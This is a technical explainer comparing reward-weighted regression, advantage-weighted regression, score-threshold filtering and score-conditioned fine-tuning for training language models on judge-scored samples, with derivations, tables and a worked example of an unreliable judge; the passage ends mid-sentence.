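# Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression as alternatives to filtering by a score threshold

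## Three ways to train on scored samples

Reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression train a model on examples of uneven quality. Both come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and both turn that problem into supervised learning. The model imitates recorded examples, giving more weight to those with better scores. For language models, a cruder and very common alternative is to discard every example below some score and train on the rest as if they were equally good. A third approach keeps every example and includes its score in the text the model reads.

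Suppose someone asks a language model why a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench on the same winter morning. The model drafts an answer claiming that the metal has a lower temperature. When prompted to criticise the draft, it writes that both objects are at the same temperature and that metal carries heat away from the hand faster. It then writes several revisions. Some fix the mistake, some fix it but add three paragraphs of thermodynamics that make the correction hard to find, and one repeats the mistake in more confident wording. A second model grades each revision from 1 to 10. The developer now has a set of scored question-and-answer pairs, and must choose how to use them to train the first model to give the better answers straight away, without the draft and the critique.

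*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for producing training data, contains a similar loop. A judge grades each sample on several dimensions and writes a note on its weaknesses. If a sample fails, the generating model rewrites it using the note. The same judge then grades the rewrite, which joins the accepted pool if it passes, so a blind spot in the judge affects both the note and the new grade.

### Fine-tuning and judges

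A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a hopelessly small number, so practitioners work with logarithms, which add where probabilities multiply. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, gives a sense of scale: a model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would put each one at a log-probability of about −10.4. Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt x and an answer y, computes the log-probability of y token by token, and nudges the model's parameters so that the sum rises. As a loss to minimise, for a model π with parameters θ, that is

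$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This formula does not depend on whether the answer is good, so fine-tuning on the confidently wrong revision raises its probability, as it would for any other text.

Information about quality has to come from the judge. The judge can be a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a whole answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person has marked the better one. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert derives the loss by treating the probability that answer A beats answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 10 to every score doesn't change how well the model fits the human comparisons.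 Neither does adding 10 on only some prompts, since both answers in a pair share a prompt. A raw score of 3.2 therefore means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The other option is to prompt an ordinary language model to grade. It typically writes an explanation followed by a verdict or a mark, which a script then extracts. According to Lambert, such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests built for reward models, but they cost less to set up and developers use them widely. Their marks can be coarse. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that gives an overall mark from 1 to 5. The paper notes that such marks bunch into a small range on narrow, heavily curated data, so for those datasets the judge compared documents in pairs instead.

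Either sort of judge can be systematically wrong. Patel gives the admittedly hyperbolic example of a reward model whose training pairs were all high quality and differed mainly in formatting. The model learns to reward formatting, and then gives well-formatted nonsense a high score.

### One loss, several weights

Let s be the judge's score for an answer. The methods that reweight the data all minimise

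$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w(s_i)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

and differ only in the function w. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, use nearly this form. They let the weight depend on the other answers to the same prompt as well, which brings in best-of-N selection, where only the top-scoring of N answers counts.

The table gives w for each method and the share of the total weight that each of four answers to one prompt would receive if they scored 4.0, 6.9, 7.1 and 9.0. The filter's cutoff is 7, and β is 1 where it appears.

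| Method | Weight w | 4.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Threshold filtering | 1 if s > cutoff, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Linear reward weighting | s (must not be negative) | 14.8% | 25.6% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| Reward-weighted regression (RWR) | exp(s/β) | 0.5% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 78.2% |
| Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) | exp((s − V(x))/β) | 0.5% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 78.2% |

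The constant β is the temperature. A smaller β concentrates more weight on the top scores, and a larger β makes the weights more equal. At β = 5, the weights in the two exponential rows would range from 13.6% for the lowest answer to 36.9% for the highest. The exponential form comes from maximising reward while keeping the new model close to the sampling policy, which is the model or mixture of models that produced the samples.

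*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) introduced AWR for simulated control tasks. AWR subtracts V(x), the expected score on the prompt, from each answer's score s, and the difference s − V(x) is the advantage. The subtraction doesn't change the relative weights of answers to the same prompt, which is why the last two rows agree, but it does change the weights across prompts. If an easy question draws answers scoring 8 and 9, and a hard one draws answers scoring 3 and 5, then with β = 1 RWR gives the worse easy answer about 20 times the weight of the better hard answer (e⁸ against e⁵), so the model trains almost entirely on easy questions. AWR, with the average of each pair as V(x), gives the better hard answer a weight of 2.7 and the worse easy answer 0.6. The case for subtracting V(x) is fairly strong, because a reward model's training leaves the level of its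 scores on each prompt arbitrary.

Linear weighting is awkward with reward models for a related reason. Scores of 1 and 2 give weights in the ratio 1 to 2. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the judge's preferences, but it changes the ratio to 11 to 12. Exponential weights keep the same ratio after such a shift. The name "reward-weighted regression" can mislead here, because Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) use it for the linear version in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. They deliberately avoid the exponential because it can change which policy counts as optimal.

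Each of these weights applies to a whole answer, so if a revision has nine good sentences and one false one, the false sentence gets the same weight as the others.

### Putting the score in the input

Score-conditioned fine-tuning leaves every weight at 1 and changes what the model reads:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, s_i)$$

At generation time the user, or a hidden template, supplies a high score. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, an early paper on this approach, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) argued that all the data can serve as supervision, because a mediocre sample is a correct example of how to obtain a mediocre score. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, placed the reward model's score between question and answer. When they asked the resulting model for time-management advice, it produced a helpful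 list with a score of 5 and a request for Python code about differential equations with a score of −5. Cui and colleagues replace the number with a word, from "low" to "high", or with the judge's written critique.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model conditioned on the label "high" would reproduce the distribution of the samples with that label, as would a model trained only on those samples. Any advantage of conditioning over filtering must therefore come from what the other samples contribute when data is limited. Cui and colleagues report gains over training on the same documents without labels, though the gains were small in supervised fine-tuning, where the average rose from 36.5 to 37.7, from 49.2 to 50.0 and from 43.7 to 45.4 on three datasets. Their baseline was unfiltered training, so these figures don't show whether conditioning works better than filtering by a score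 threshold.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that conditioning on a return far above any in the training data is extrapolation, and the training objective does not constrain what the model does there. Hu and colleagues asked for a score of 5.0 because it worked better, although most of their scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. The survey adds that where outcomes are partly random, conditioning on a high return favours actions that sometimes give very high returns over those with a high average. A noisy judge presumably has the same effect, because some samples are labelled "high" by luck.

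### For and against a cutoff

Filtering needs no new loss and no temperature. Samples are generated and scored, those below the threshold are discarded, and the usual fine-tuning code runs on the rest. This removes all the samples that the judge recognised as bad, and none of the remaining samples can dominate the others. Lambert calls the recipe a strong baseline, and it remains in current use. *WHALE* (2026) updates model weights only by supervised learning on the model's own attempts that a verifier accepted. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes filtering reasoning samples by a correctness threshold and by agreement between samples, which left about a million examples. When the verifier outputs only 1 or 0, as in *WHALE*, filtering loses no information about how good a sample is and is equivalent to linear weighting.

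With graded scores, the cutoff looks arbitrary. In the table, a sample scoring 7.1 counts as much as one scoring 9.0, while one scoring 6.9 is dropped, even though few judges would reproduce the difference between 6.9 and 7.1 if asked twice. A cutoff can also drop every answer to a prompt. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the five best answers overall (a cutoff of 0.65 would do the same) leaves one prompt with two answers and another, whose best answer scored 0.6, with none. Taking the best answer per prompt avoids this, but it means training on a bad answer when all the answers to a prompt are bad.

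Filtering can discard a large share of the samples. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compares it directly with reward-weighted regression (RWR) on a model that generates images. A cutoff of 0.5 on the judge's score kept 204,181 of 357,300 samples, or 57.1%. RWR on the full set beat filtering on every benchmark reported, and on several benchmarks filtering did not improve on the starting model. The scores fell into two clusters with the cutoff between them, which should favour filtering. However, the comparison covers only one model and one cutoff.

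### No weight falls below zero

Filtering and all the graded weights in the table assign each sample a weight that is zero or positive, so they can train the model to imitate a sample or leave it out, but they can't train it to avoid one. This holds for AWR even when the advantage is negative. An advantage of −2 at β = 1 gives a weight of 0.14, so the model still imitates the sample, but less strongly.

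Poor answers do become less likely, but only indirectly. Štrupl and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, one round of linear weighting multiplies an action's probability by its expected return divided by the average expected return. Two equally likely answers worth 8 and 4 would move to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The second falls only because probabilities must sum to one. With a finite batch, poor answers can even become more likely. If all the answers sampled for a prompt are bad, training raises their probability and lowers the probability of the answers that were not sampled.

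Tajwar and colleagues found that methods that lower the probability of some responses, or that keep sampling from the current model, generally outperform pure likelihood training, except when the good responses are already likely under the starting model. Revisions written with a critique in view may well be unlikely given only the question, in which case pure likelihood training would be at a disadvantage in the railing example.

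Negative weights cause a problem in the usual log-probability loss, as *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. As the probability of a negatively weighted answer approaches zero, the loss falls without limit and the gradient with respect to that probability grows without limit, so the optimiser keeps pushing down an answer it has already suppressed. *RIFT* instead uses the plain probability for negative samples. On the MATH dataset this beat filtering for all three models tested, with average accuracy rising from 25.6% to 37.0%, from 45.8% to 48.7% and from 42.4% to 44.3%. Correct answers had weight 1 and incorrect ones −0.2, so the loss differs from filtering only in the negative term. But the filtering runs used a learning rate five times as high and different training software, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the negative samples.

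Those rewards also came from checking final answers, which is far more reliable than grading prose. With an unreliable judge, negative weights can train the model to avoid a good revision that was mistakenly given a low score, whereas non-negative weights would only give that revision little or no influence. For non-negative weights, the more harmful mistake is a high score for a bad answer. Compared with filtering, a graded weight reduces that answer's influence if its score barely clears the cutoff, but increases it if its score is the highest in the batch.

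## Advantage-weighted regression and the origin of exponential weights

Roboticists added an exponential to reward-weighted regression in 2007 because their method needed positive rewards. Later work derived the same exponential weight from a limit on how far a policy may move from the one that produced the data. Only that derivation shows what β controls, and it also shows that the usual loss departs from the theory at one step.

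### From payoffs to exponentials

The method goes back to Hinton's 1989 procedure, which multiplies the probability of each action by its relative payoff. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that under certain circumstances the procedure always raises the average reward, even though it can change the parameters in large steps. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between calculating a weight for each data point and refitting the model with those weights.

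Here the weight is the reward itself, as if an action's probability of success were proportional to its reward. Successful actions would then follow the old distribution multiplied by the reward. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that linear reward weighting is equivalent to imitating successes when rewards are strictly positive.

The analogy fails when rewards are negative. Adding a constant fixes this if the rewards have a known lower bound, but those in Peters and Schaal's *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007) had none. They therefore transformed the rewards with an exponential, τ·exp(−τr), which is always positive and keeps the rewards in the same order. (The weight falls as r rises, so r is effectively a cost in this formula.) Here 1/τ plays the role of β. They reset it after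 every round to the weighted average cost, so the weights became more selective as the robot improved. In a one-dimensional toy problem, learning was four times as fast with this adjustment as with a fixed value. A simulated three-joint arm learned to trace a figure of eight in about two hours of real-time training, with motor commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A seven-joint arm took about six hours, and its commands were further from the optimum.

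As Štrupl and colleagues point out, Peters and Schaal considered only immediate rewards, where each action earns its own reward and has no later consequences. This setting was restrictive for robotics, but it describes a language model answering a single prompt quite well.

Several groups then developed related methods. Neumann and Peters used the name "advantage-weighted regression" in 2008 for a somewhat different algorithm. Peters, Mülling and Altün derived similar weights from a KL limit in 2010. In 2018, a year before Peng and colleagues published AWR, Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained policies on recorded data with exponential advantage weights in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*. According to appliedAI's review of these methods, a conference rejected the AWR paper, mainly because reviewers found it too similar to earlier methods and no better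 than the leading algorithms. The complaint about originality seems fair for the weight itself. Peng and colleagues added a simple way to combine that weight with a learned baseline and a store of old data, and they explained clearly where the weight comes from.

### Deriving the weight

Peng and colleagues write of states, actions and returns, a return being the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later rewards discounted. For a language model the state is a prompt x, the action is a whole answer y, and the return is the judge's score s(x, y). With μ(y|x) for the sampling policy's probability of giving answer y, and A(x, y) for the advantage s(x, y) − V(x), the expected improvement of a new policy π over μ is

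$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]$$

A robot's actions affect which states it reaches next, so Peng and colleagues have to approximate at this point. They evaluate the new policy on the states that the old one visited. This is accurate only while the two policies are close, so they limit the distance between them. The formula is exact for a model that answers one prompt at a time, because its answers don't affect which prompts it receives. Such a model still needs a limit, because without one the best policy puts all its probability on whichever answer the judge scores highest, even if that score is a mistake.

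The limit is an upper bound ε on the average KL divergence from μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\Big] \le \epsilon$$

The standard way to maximise under a constraint is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier. Here β multiplies the unused part of the KL allowance, and for each prompt a further multiplier α makes the probabilities sum to one. With p(x) for the frequency of each prompt, the Lagrangian is

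$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x p(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)A(x,y) + \beta\Big(\epsilon - \sum_x p(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\Big) + \sum_x \alpha_x\Big(1-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to a single probability π(y|x) to zero gives

$$p(x)\Big[A(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} - \beta\Big] - \alpha_x = 0$$

and solving for log π gives

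$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = \log\mu(y\mid x) + \frac{A(x,y)}{\beta} - \Big(1+\frac{\alpha_x}{\beta\,p(x)}\Big)$$

The final bracket is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Its only job is to make the probabilities sum to one, so it can be written as log Z(x). Exponentiating both sides gives the target policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

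The weights are exponential because KL divergence contains a logarithm, and solving for π requires inverting it. A different measure of distance would give different weights.

Suppose the sampling policy gives a good answer (score 9) 10% of the time, a mediocre one (score 7) 30% of the time and a bad one (score 4) 60% of the time. The table shows the target policy for three values of β.

| | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average score | KL | Z |
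|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling policy | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 5.4 | 0 | – |
| Target, β = 5 | 19.2% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 6.1 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Target, β = 2 | 38.5% | 42.5% | 19.0% | 7.2 | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Target, β = 1 | 69.1% | 28.1% | 2.8% | 8.3 | 1.23 | 5.29 |

Because β is the multiplier of the KL limit, the average score at the optimum rises by β points per extra unit of KL divergence. Between β = 2 and β = 1 in the table, the average rises by 1.1 points for 0.78 extra units of KL, or 1.4 points per unit, which is between the two values of β, as expected. Strictly, one would choose ε and solve for β, and earlier methods did adjust β during training. Peng and colleagues found that a fixed β also worked, although it doesn't directly control how far the model moves, since that also depends on how widely the scores are spread.

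In the derivation, the limit keeps the new model close to μ, the process that generated the samples. If the samples are revisions written with a critique in view, μ is the whole revision process, so the model stays near the revisions and not its own first drafts. A 2023 variant for language models by Zhu and colleagues, described by appliedAI, measures distance from the initial model instead. In both versions, if the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the new model does too, even if the judge would have scored it highly.

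### From the target policy to a training loss

The target π* is a formula, and a developer needs a network. The last step is therefore to find the network π_θ with the smallest KL divergence from π* to π_θ, averaged over prompts. The term that involves only π* doesn't depend on θ, which leaves this loss to minimise:

$$-\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi^*(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{A(x,y)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

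The right-hand side is an average over answers from μ that the developer already has. The developer doesn't need to know the probability μ assigned to each answer, which helps when the answers come from a mixture of old models or from a revision process whose probabilities would be awkward to compute. Apart from the factor 1/Z(x), this is ordinary fine-tuning with each sample's loss multiplied by exp(A/β).

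Wang and colleagues prove that, if the advantages are correct, the exponential is one of a family of weights that favour higher advantages and give a policy at least as good as the original. They also compared the exponential with a linear weight, 1 + A/β, which is close to it when A/β is small. (Their β multiplies the advantage, so it is the reciprocal of the temperature used here.) On a car-racing simulator, plain imitation earned a reward of 2,710 per episode. At a temperature of 4 the linear weight did better than the exponential, with 6,396 against 5,583. At a temperature of 1 the exponential did better, with 9,492 against 7,152. Because the linear weight, unlike the exponential, turns negative for sufficiently bad actions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curve's shape. The advantages also came from rewards in a simulator, so the experiment doesn't test how a low temperature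 behaves when the scores are wrong.

### What the baseline does

The AWR loss that people use omits the factor 1/Z(x), which drops out between two lines of the derivation in Peng and colleagues' appendix. appliedAI calls this a small mistake and says that Peng and colleagues acknowledged it in private correspondence. Wang and colleagues had already worked out in 2018 that, without the factor, the network still imitates π* but each prompt is weighted in proportion to its Z(x). A network able to fit every prompt perfectly would still reach π*, but real networks have to fit some prompts less well to fit others better, so the weighting affects what they learn.

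Subtracting the baseline V(x) matters only because the loss omits the normaliser Z(x), and the baseline roughly substitutes for it. The subtraction multiplies every weight on a prompt by the same factor, exp(−V(x)/β). In the formula for π*, this factor appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels, so the target policy is the same with or without the baseline. If the loss kept the correct 1/Z(x), reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression would be the same method, and the weights on each prompt would average exactly 1.

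It's a good substitute for the purpose of keeping states with high average returns from dominating training. In the earlier example, the easy question has answers scoring 8 and 9, and the hard one has answers scoring 3 and 5. At β = 1, the easy question gets 66 times the total weight of the hard one without a baseline, while with a baseline the hard question gets 1.4 times the weight of the easy one. In robotics, a state with a high average return corresponds to the easy question. A walking robot in mid-stride will collect a lot of reward whatever it does in the next fraction of a second, while a robot that is tipping over will collect little. Without the baseline, training concentrates on states where the robot is already stable, and the policy learns little about the best way to avoid a fall.

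The remaining imbalance comes from the spread of scores. Z(x) is never below 1, and for normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ it equals exp(σ²/2β²), which is 1.6 when σ = β, 7.4 when σ = 2β, and 90 when σ = 3β. AWR therefore gives more weight to prompts whose answers differ a lot in score. There is much to learn from some of these prompts, but on others the judge may be erratic, because noise also widens the spread. Zhu and colleagues argue that Z(x) is close to 1 for language models, but their argument requires A/β to be small, and appliedAI's reviewer doubts that this holds at the β of 0.1 in their experiments. In the table above, Z is close to 1 only at β = 5.

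Some implementations do normalise the weights, but over each training batch. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, derive the same exponential weight in the same way. Their algorithm, as described in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch. This keeps the total weight per batch constant, but it doesn't restore Z(x), because the divisor is the same for every prompt in the batch. It also makes a sample's weight depend on which other samples are drawn with it. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting estimate as biased and noisier than drawing samples with probability proportional to exp(A/β) and weighting them equally.

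The simplest estimate of V(x) for a prompt x is the average score of several answers to it. With only one answer per prompt, that average equals the answer's own score, so every advantage is zero and AWR becomes plain fine-tuning. A separate network that predicts V(x) from the prompt avoids this problem, but not a deeper one identified in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021). If the data contain a single action for each state, a sufficiently flexible policy fitted to convergence gives that action probability 1, whether its weight was 20 or 0.05, because there is no other action in that state for the weight to favour it over.

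They demonstrated this on a small game in which the player flips one of N bits at each of five steps, gaining a point for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing a point for the reverse. AWR began to do worse at N = 8, where the game has 1,280 states. Their own method, which considers several actions per state, still did well at N = 30. Fine-tuning usually stops long before a model has memorised its data, so the weights would retain some influence even with one answer per prompt, but the result is a strong reason to sample several answers per prompt.

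### The 2019 experiments

Peng and colleagues tested AWR on OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. In most of the tasks, the policy makes a jointed body run or walk, while in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft by choosing which engine to fire. In each iteration, AWR ran the policy to collect about 2,000 new samples and added them to a replay buffer of the latest 50,000. It then trained the value function and the policy on random batches from this buffer. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final returns over five runs with different random seeds. SAC (soft actor-critic) was among the strongest of the other algorithms they ran.

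| Task | AWR | RWR | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5067 ± 256 | 181 ± 19 | 5909 ± 371 |
| HalfCheetah | 9136 ± 184 | 1400 ± 370 | 9297 ± 1206 |
| Hopper | 3405 ± 121 | 605 ± 114 | 2769 ± 552 |
| Humanoid | 4996 ± 697 | 509 ± 18 | 8048 ± 700 |
| Walker2d | 5813 ± 483 | 406 ± 64 | 5805 ± 587 |
| LunarLander | 229 ± 2 | 185 ± 23 | – |

The gap between AWR and RWR can't be attributed to the baseline alone. The RWR results come from Peng and colleagues' own implementation, which differed from AWR in other ways. Standard RWR discards its data after each update, while AWR reuses old data. AWR also estimates returns by combining observed rewards with the value function's predictions, which reduces noise.

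Ablation experiments separated these effects by removing one component at a time. Without the baseline, performance fell noticeably. Without old data, training became unstable and results worsened, perhaps because the policy overfitted the small fresh batch. Using only the observed returns reduced performance less, and AWR remained competitive on some tasks. When the buffer size was varied from 5,000 to 500,000 samples, small buffers could make training unstable, while large ones made it steadier but slower. The derivation predicts this slowness, because the buffer is the sampling policy and a buffer full of old data ties the new policy to old behaviour.

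In a second set of tasks, simulated characters imitated recorded movements, and returns ran from 0 to 1. RWR almost completely failed with a humanoid, scoring 0.03 on a cartwheel and 0.05 on a spinning kick, against 0.78 and 0.77 for AWR. With a dog, RWR matched AWR at trotting (0.86 each) and came close at cantering (0.78 against 0.86) and turning (0.75 against 0.82). Peng and colleagues suggest that the dog's ordinary locomotion was easier than the humanoid's acrobatics. Another possible reason, which they didn't test, is that the average return varies little between states in a steady gait, so subtracting it as a baseline changes little.

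In the experiment most like fine-tuning on scored samples, AWR learned only from fixed datasets of a million time steps, recorded from an already trained policy. The policies it learned were as good as or better than the one that produced the recordings. Nair and colleagues got less favorable results when training continued on new data. On HalfCheetah, starting from 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker attempts, they found AWR about ten times slower than algorithms that learn to predict the return of each action. They were proposing a competing algorithm of that type. Their objection also concerns how AWR estimates long-run returns, which matters less when a judge scores a complete answer at once.

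### Why the weights have a cap

Peng and colleagues report that the exponential weights occasionally became very large and could make the gradients explode, so they replaced each weight w with min(w, w_max). Their appendix gives a temperature of β = 0.05 and a cap of w_max = 20 for all experiments. Without the cap, an advantage of 1 would receive a weight of about 485 million at that temperature.

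Large weights are partly due to luck. The derivation uses the expected return of an action, but the algorithm usually has the return from only one attempt. At β = 0.05, a return that is 0.1 too high by chance multiplies the weight by 7.4, and one that is 0.1 too low divides it by 7.4. If both are equally likely, the average weight is 3.8 times what it should be. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this kind and say that the method worked well despite it. The same arithmetic applies when a judge's scores vary from one grading to the next.

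The cap takes effect when the advantage reaches β·ln(w_max), which is 0.15 with their settings. Every action above that level gets a weight of 20, and an action at −0.15 gets 0.05, so the weights vary mostly for advantages between −0.15 and 0.15. If advantages usually fell well outside that range, clipped AWR would be close to threshold filtering with the cutoff at each state's average return. That was probably not the case in their experiments, since Peng and colleagues describe excessive weights as occasional.

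The same cap has a very different effect with another β. For a judge that grades from 1 to 10, with β = 1, a cap of 20 affects only answers that score at least 3 points above their prompt's average. If the judge overrates an answer by 2 points, that answer can get 7.4 times its proper weight without reaching the cap.

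## A worked example: eight revisions and an unreliable judge

Suppose the model in the railing example writes eight revisions, and a judge scores them −1.2, −0.8, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 4.0. The first seven scores are accurate. The eighth revision repeats the mistake in more confident wording and should score −1.0, but the judge gives it 4.0 because of its confident tone. The numbers are made up, so the results below are arithmetic, not experimental findings.

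The table gives the bad revision's share of the total weight under each method. It also gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that the weighted set is worth. The last column is the weighted average of the scores the revisions deserve.

| Method | Share of the bad revision | Effective sample size | Average deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.5% | 8 | −0.21 |
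| Filtering at 0 | 25% | 4 | 0.15 |
| Exponential, β = 5 | 24% | 7.0 | −0.25 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | 51% | 3.3 | −0.46 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 87% | 1.3 | −0.84 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 99.6% | 1.0 | −0.99 |
| Exponential, β = 1, cap of 20 | 72% | 1.9 | −0.63 |

Filtering at 0 is the only method here that does better than plain fine-tuning. Four revisions pass, and the one scoring 4.0 counts no more than the one scoring 0.2. At β = 5 the bad revision has almost the same share as under filtering, but the other seven have such similar weights that they provide little improvement to offset it. At β = 1 the model trains almost entirely on the bad revision.

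The cap helps less than one might expect. It cuts the bad revision's weight from 54.6 to 20, but the other seven weights add up to only 7.8. Reducing the bad revision's share to 25% would take a cap of about 2.6, barely above the best honest revision's weight of 2.46. The cap also makes RWR and AWR differ on a single prompt. AWR subtracts the average score of 0.41, which shrinks the other seven weights but leaves the bad revision's weight at the cap of 20, so the bad revision's share is 79% under AWR and 72% under RWR.

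Exponential weighting with β = 0.5 and the filter are about equally selective when the judge is right. If the judge had given the eighth revision the −1.0 it deserves, both methods would reach an average of 0.53, with effective sample sizes of 3.1 for the weighting and 3 for the filter. The single error lowers the filter's average to 0.15 and the weighting's to −0.99.

But the eighth revision might deserve its 4.0, in which case the average would be 3.54 with exponential weights at β = 1 and 1.40 with the filter. Going by the expected average alone, β = 1 is better than the filter whenever the chance that the top score is right exceeds about 32%. The case against a low temperature therefore depends on how often the highest scores are wrong, rather than on how often the judge is wrong overall.

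The shares in the table are also the probabilities that "soft" best-of-N sampling would return each revision. This method draws N answers and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/β). At β = 1 it would return the bad revision 87% of the time, and as β approaches zero it becomes ordinary best-of-N, which always returns the bad revision. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) show in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that with unlimited samples and bounded scores, soft best-of-N produces the same distribution as the target policy π*.

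Drawing more revisions dilutes a single error, but slowly when the weights are exponential. With 63 other revisions whose scores are spread like those of the seven above, the bad one still gets 44% of the weight at β = 1, compared with 3.6% under the filter. More revisions also give the judge more chances to make such an error. If it badly overrates 2% of answers, the chance of a batch containing at least one overrated answer is 15% for a batch of eight and 73% for a batch of 64.

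### Effective sample size

The effective sample size comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance of a single one by n. If the measurements have weights w, the variance of the weighted average is that of a single measurement multiplied by Σw²/(Σw)². The reciprocal of this factor therefore does the job that n does in an ordinary average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

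Statisticians often credit the formula for effective sample size to Kish, according to *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026). With equal weights, the effective sample size is n. At β = 1, the eight weights sum to 62.4 and their squares sum to 2,993, so the effective sample size is 1.3. The gradient from that batch is about as noisy as one computed from a single revision.

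Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, ran into this problem with robot demonstrations of mixed quality. They point out that the same temperature can give nearly equal weights on a task with small advantages, but weights that are too large for a 32-bit number, or concentrated on one sample in the batch, on a task with large advantages. They rescale the advantages in each batch to run from 0 to 1, which guarantees an effective sample size of at least 46 in a batch of 256.

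*Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) measures what happens as weights sharpen. Its weights correct for a mismatch between the states in the recorded data and those the policy visits, so they don't come from a judge. But the experiment raises them to a power p, which for exponential weights is the same as dividing β by p. After 200 updates, the median effective sample size was 78% of the data at p = 0.2, 54% at p = 0.5 and 1.4% at p = 1. The largest weight rose from 2.5 to 6.9 to 147 times the average. Moderate sharpening helped. After 80 updates, returns were 5.1 points above those of unweighted training at p = 0.2 and 6.9 points above at p = 0.5, but 16.2 points below at p = 1.

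A low effective sample size shows only that the weight is concentrated on a few revisions. At β = 1 it would be 1.3 whether or not the eighth revision deserved its score of 4.0. A bound on concentration doesn't make the ranking accurate, as Tang and colleagues say of their own guarantee.

### Random error in every score

A judge can also be slightly wrong about every answer. The simplest model of this is s = q + z, where s is the score, q is the answer's true quality and z is an independent error. Suppose q and z are both normally distributed with mean zero, and there are many samples.

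For a normal variable with variance v, the average of exp(ts) is exp(t²v/2). Setting t to 1/β gives the average weight, and setting it to 2/β gives the average squared weight. The effective sample size as a fraction of the number of samples is then

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[w]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{e^{\mathrm{Var}(s)/\beta^2}}{e^{2\mathrm{Var}(s)/\beta^2}} = e^{-\mathrm{Var}(s)/\beta^2}$$

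The gain in true quality also has a simple form. The weight exp(s/β) is the product of exp(q/β) and exp(z/β), and since the error is independent of quality, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of q. Multiplying a normal density by exp(q/β) gives

$$-\frac{q^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)} + \frac{q}{\beta} = -\frac{\big(q - \mathrm{Var}(q)/\beta\big)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)} + \text{constant}$$

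in the exponent, which is the same bell curve shifted by Var(q)/β. So true quality rises by Var(q)/β. By the same argument the average error rises by Var(z)/β, and the average score rises by the sum, Var(s)/β. The share of the score gain that is real is Var(q)/Var(s).

Filtering has the same conversion rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the expected true quality of an answer with a known score, which with averages of zero is

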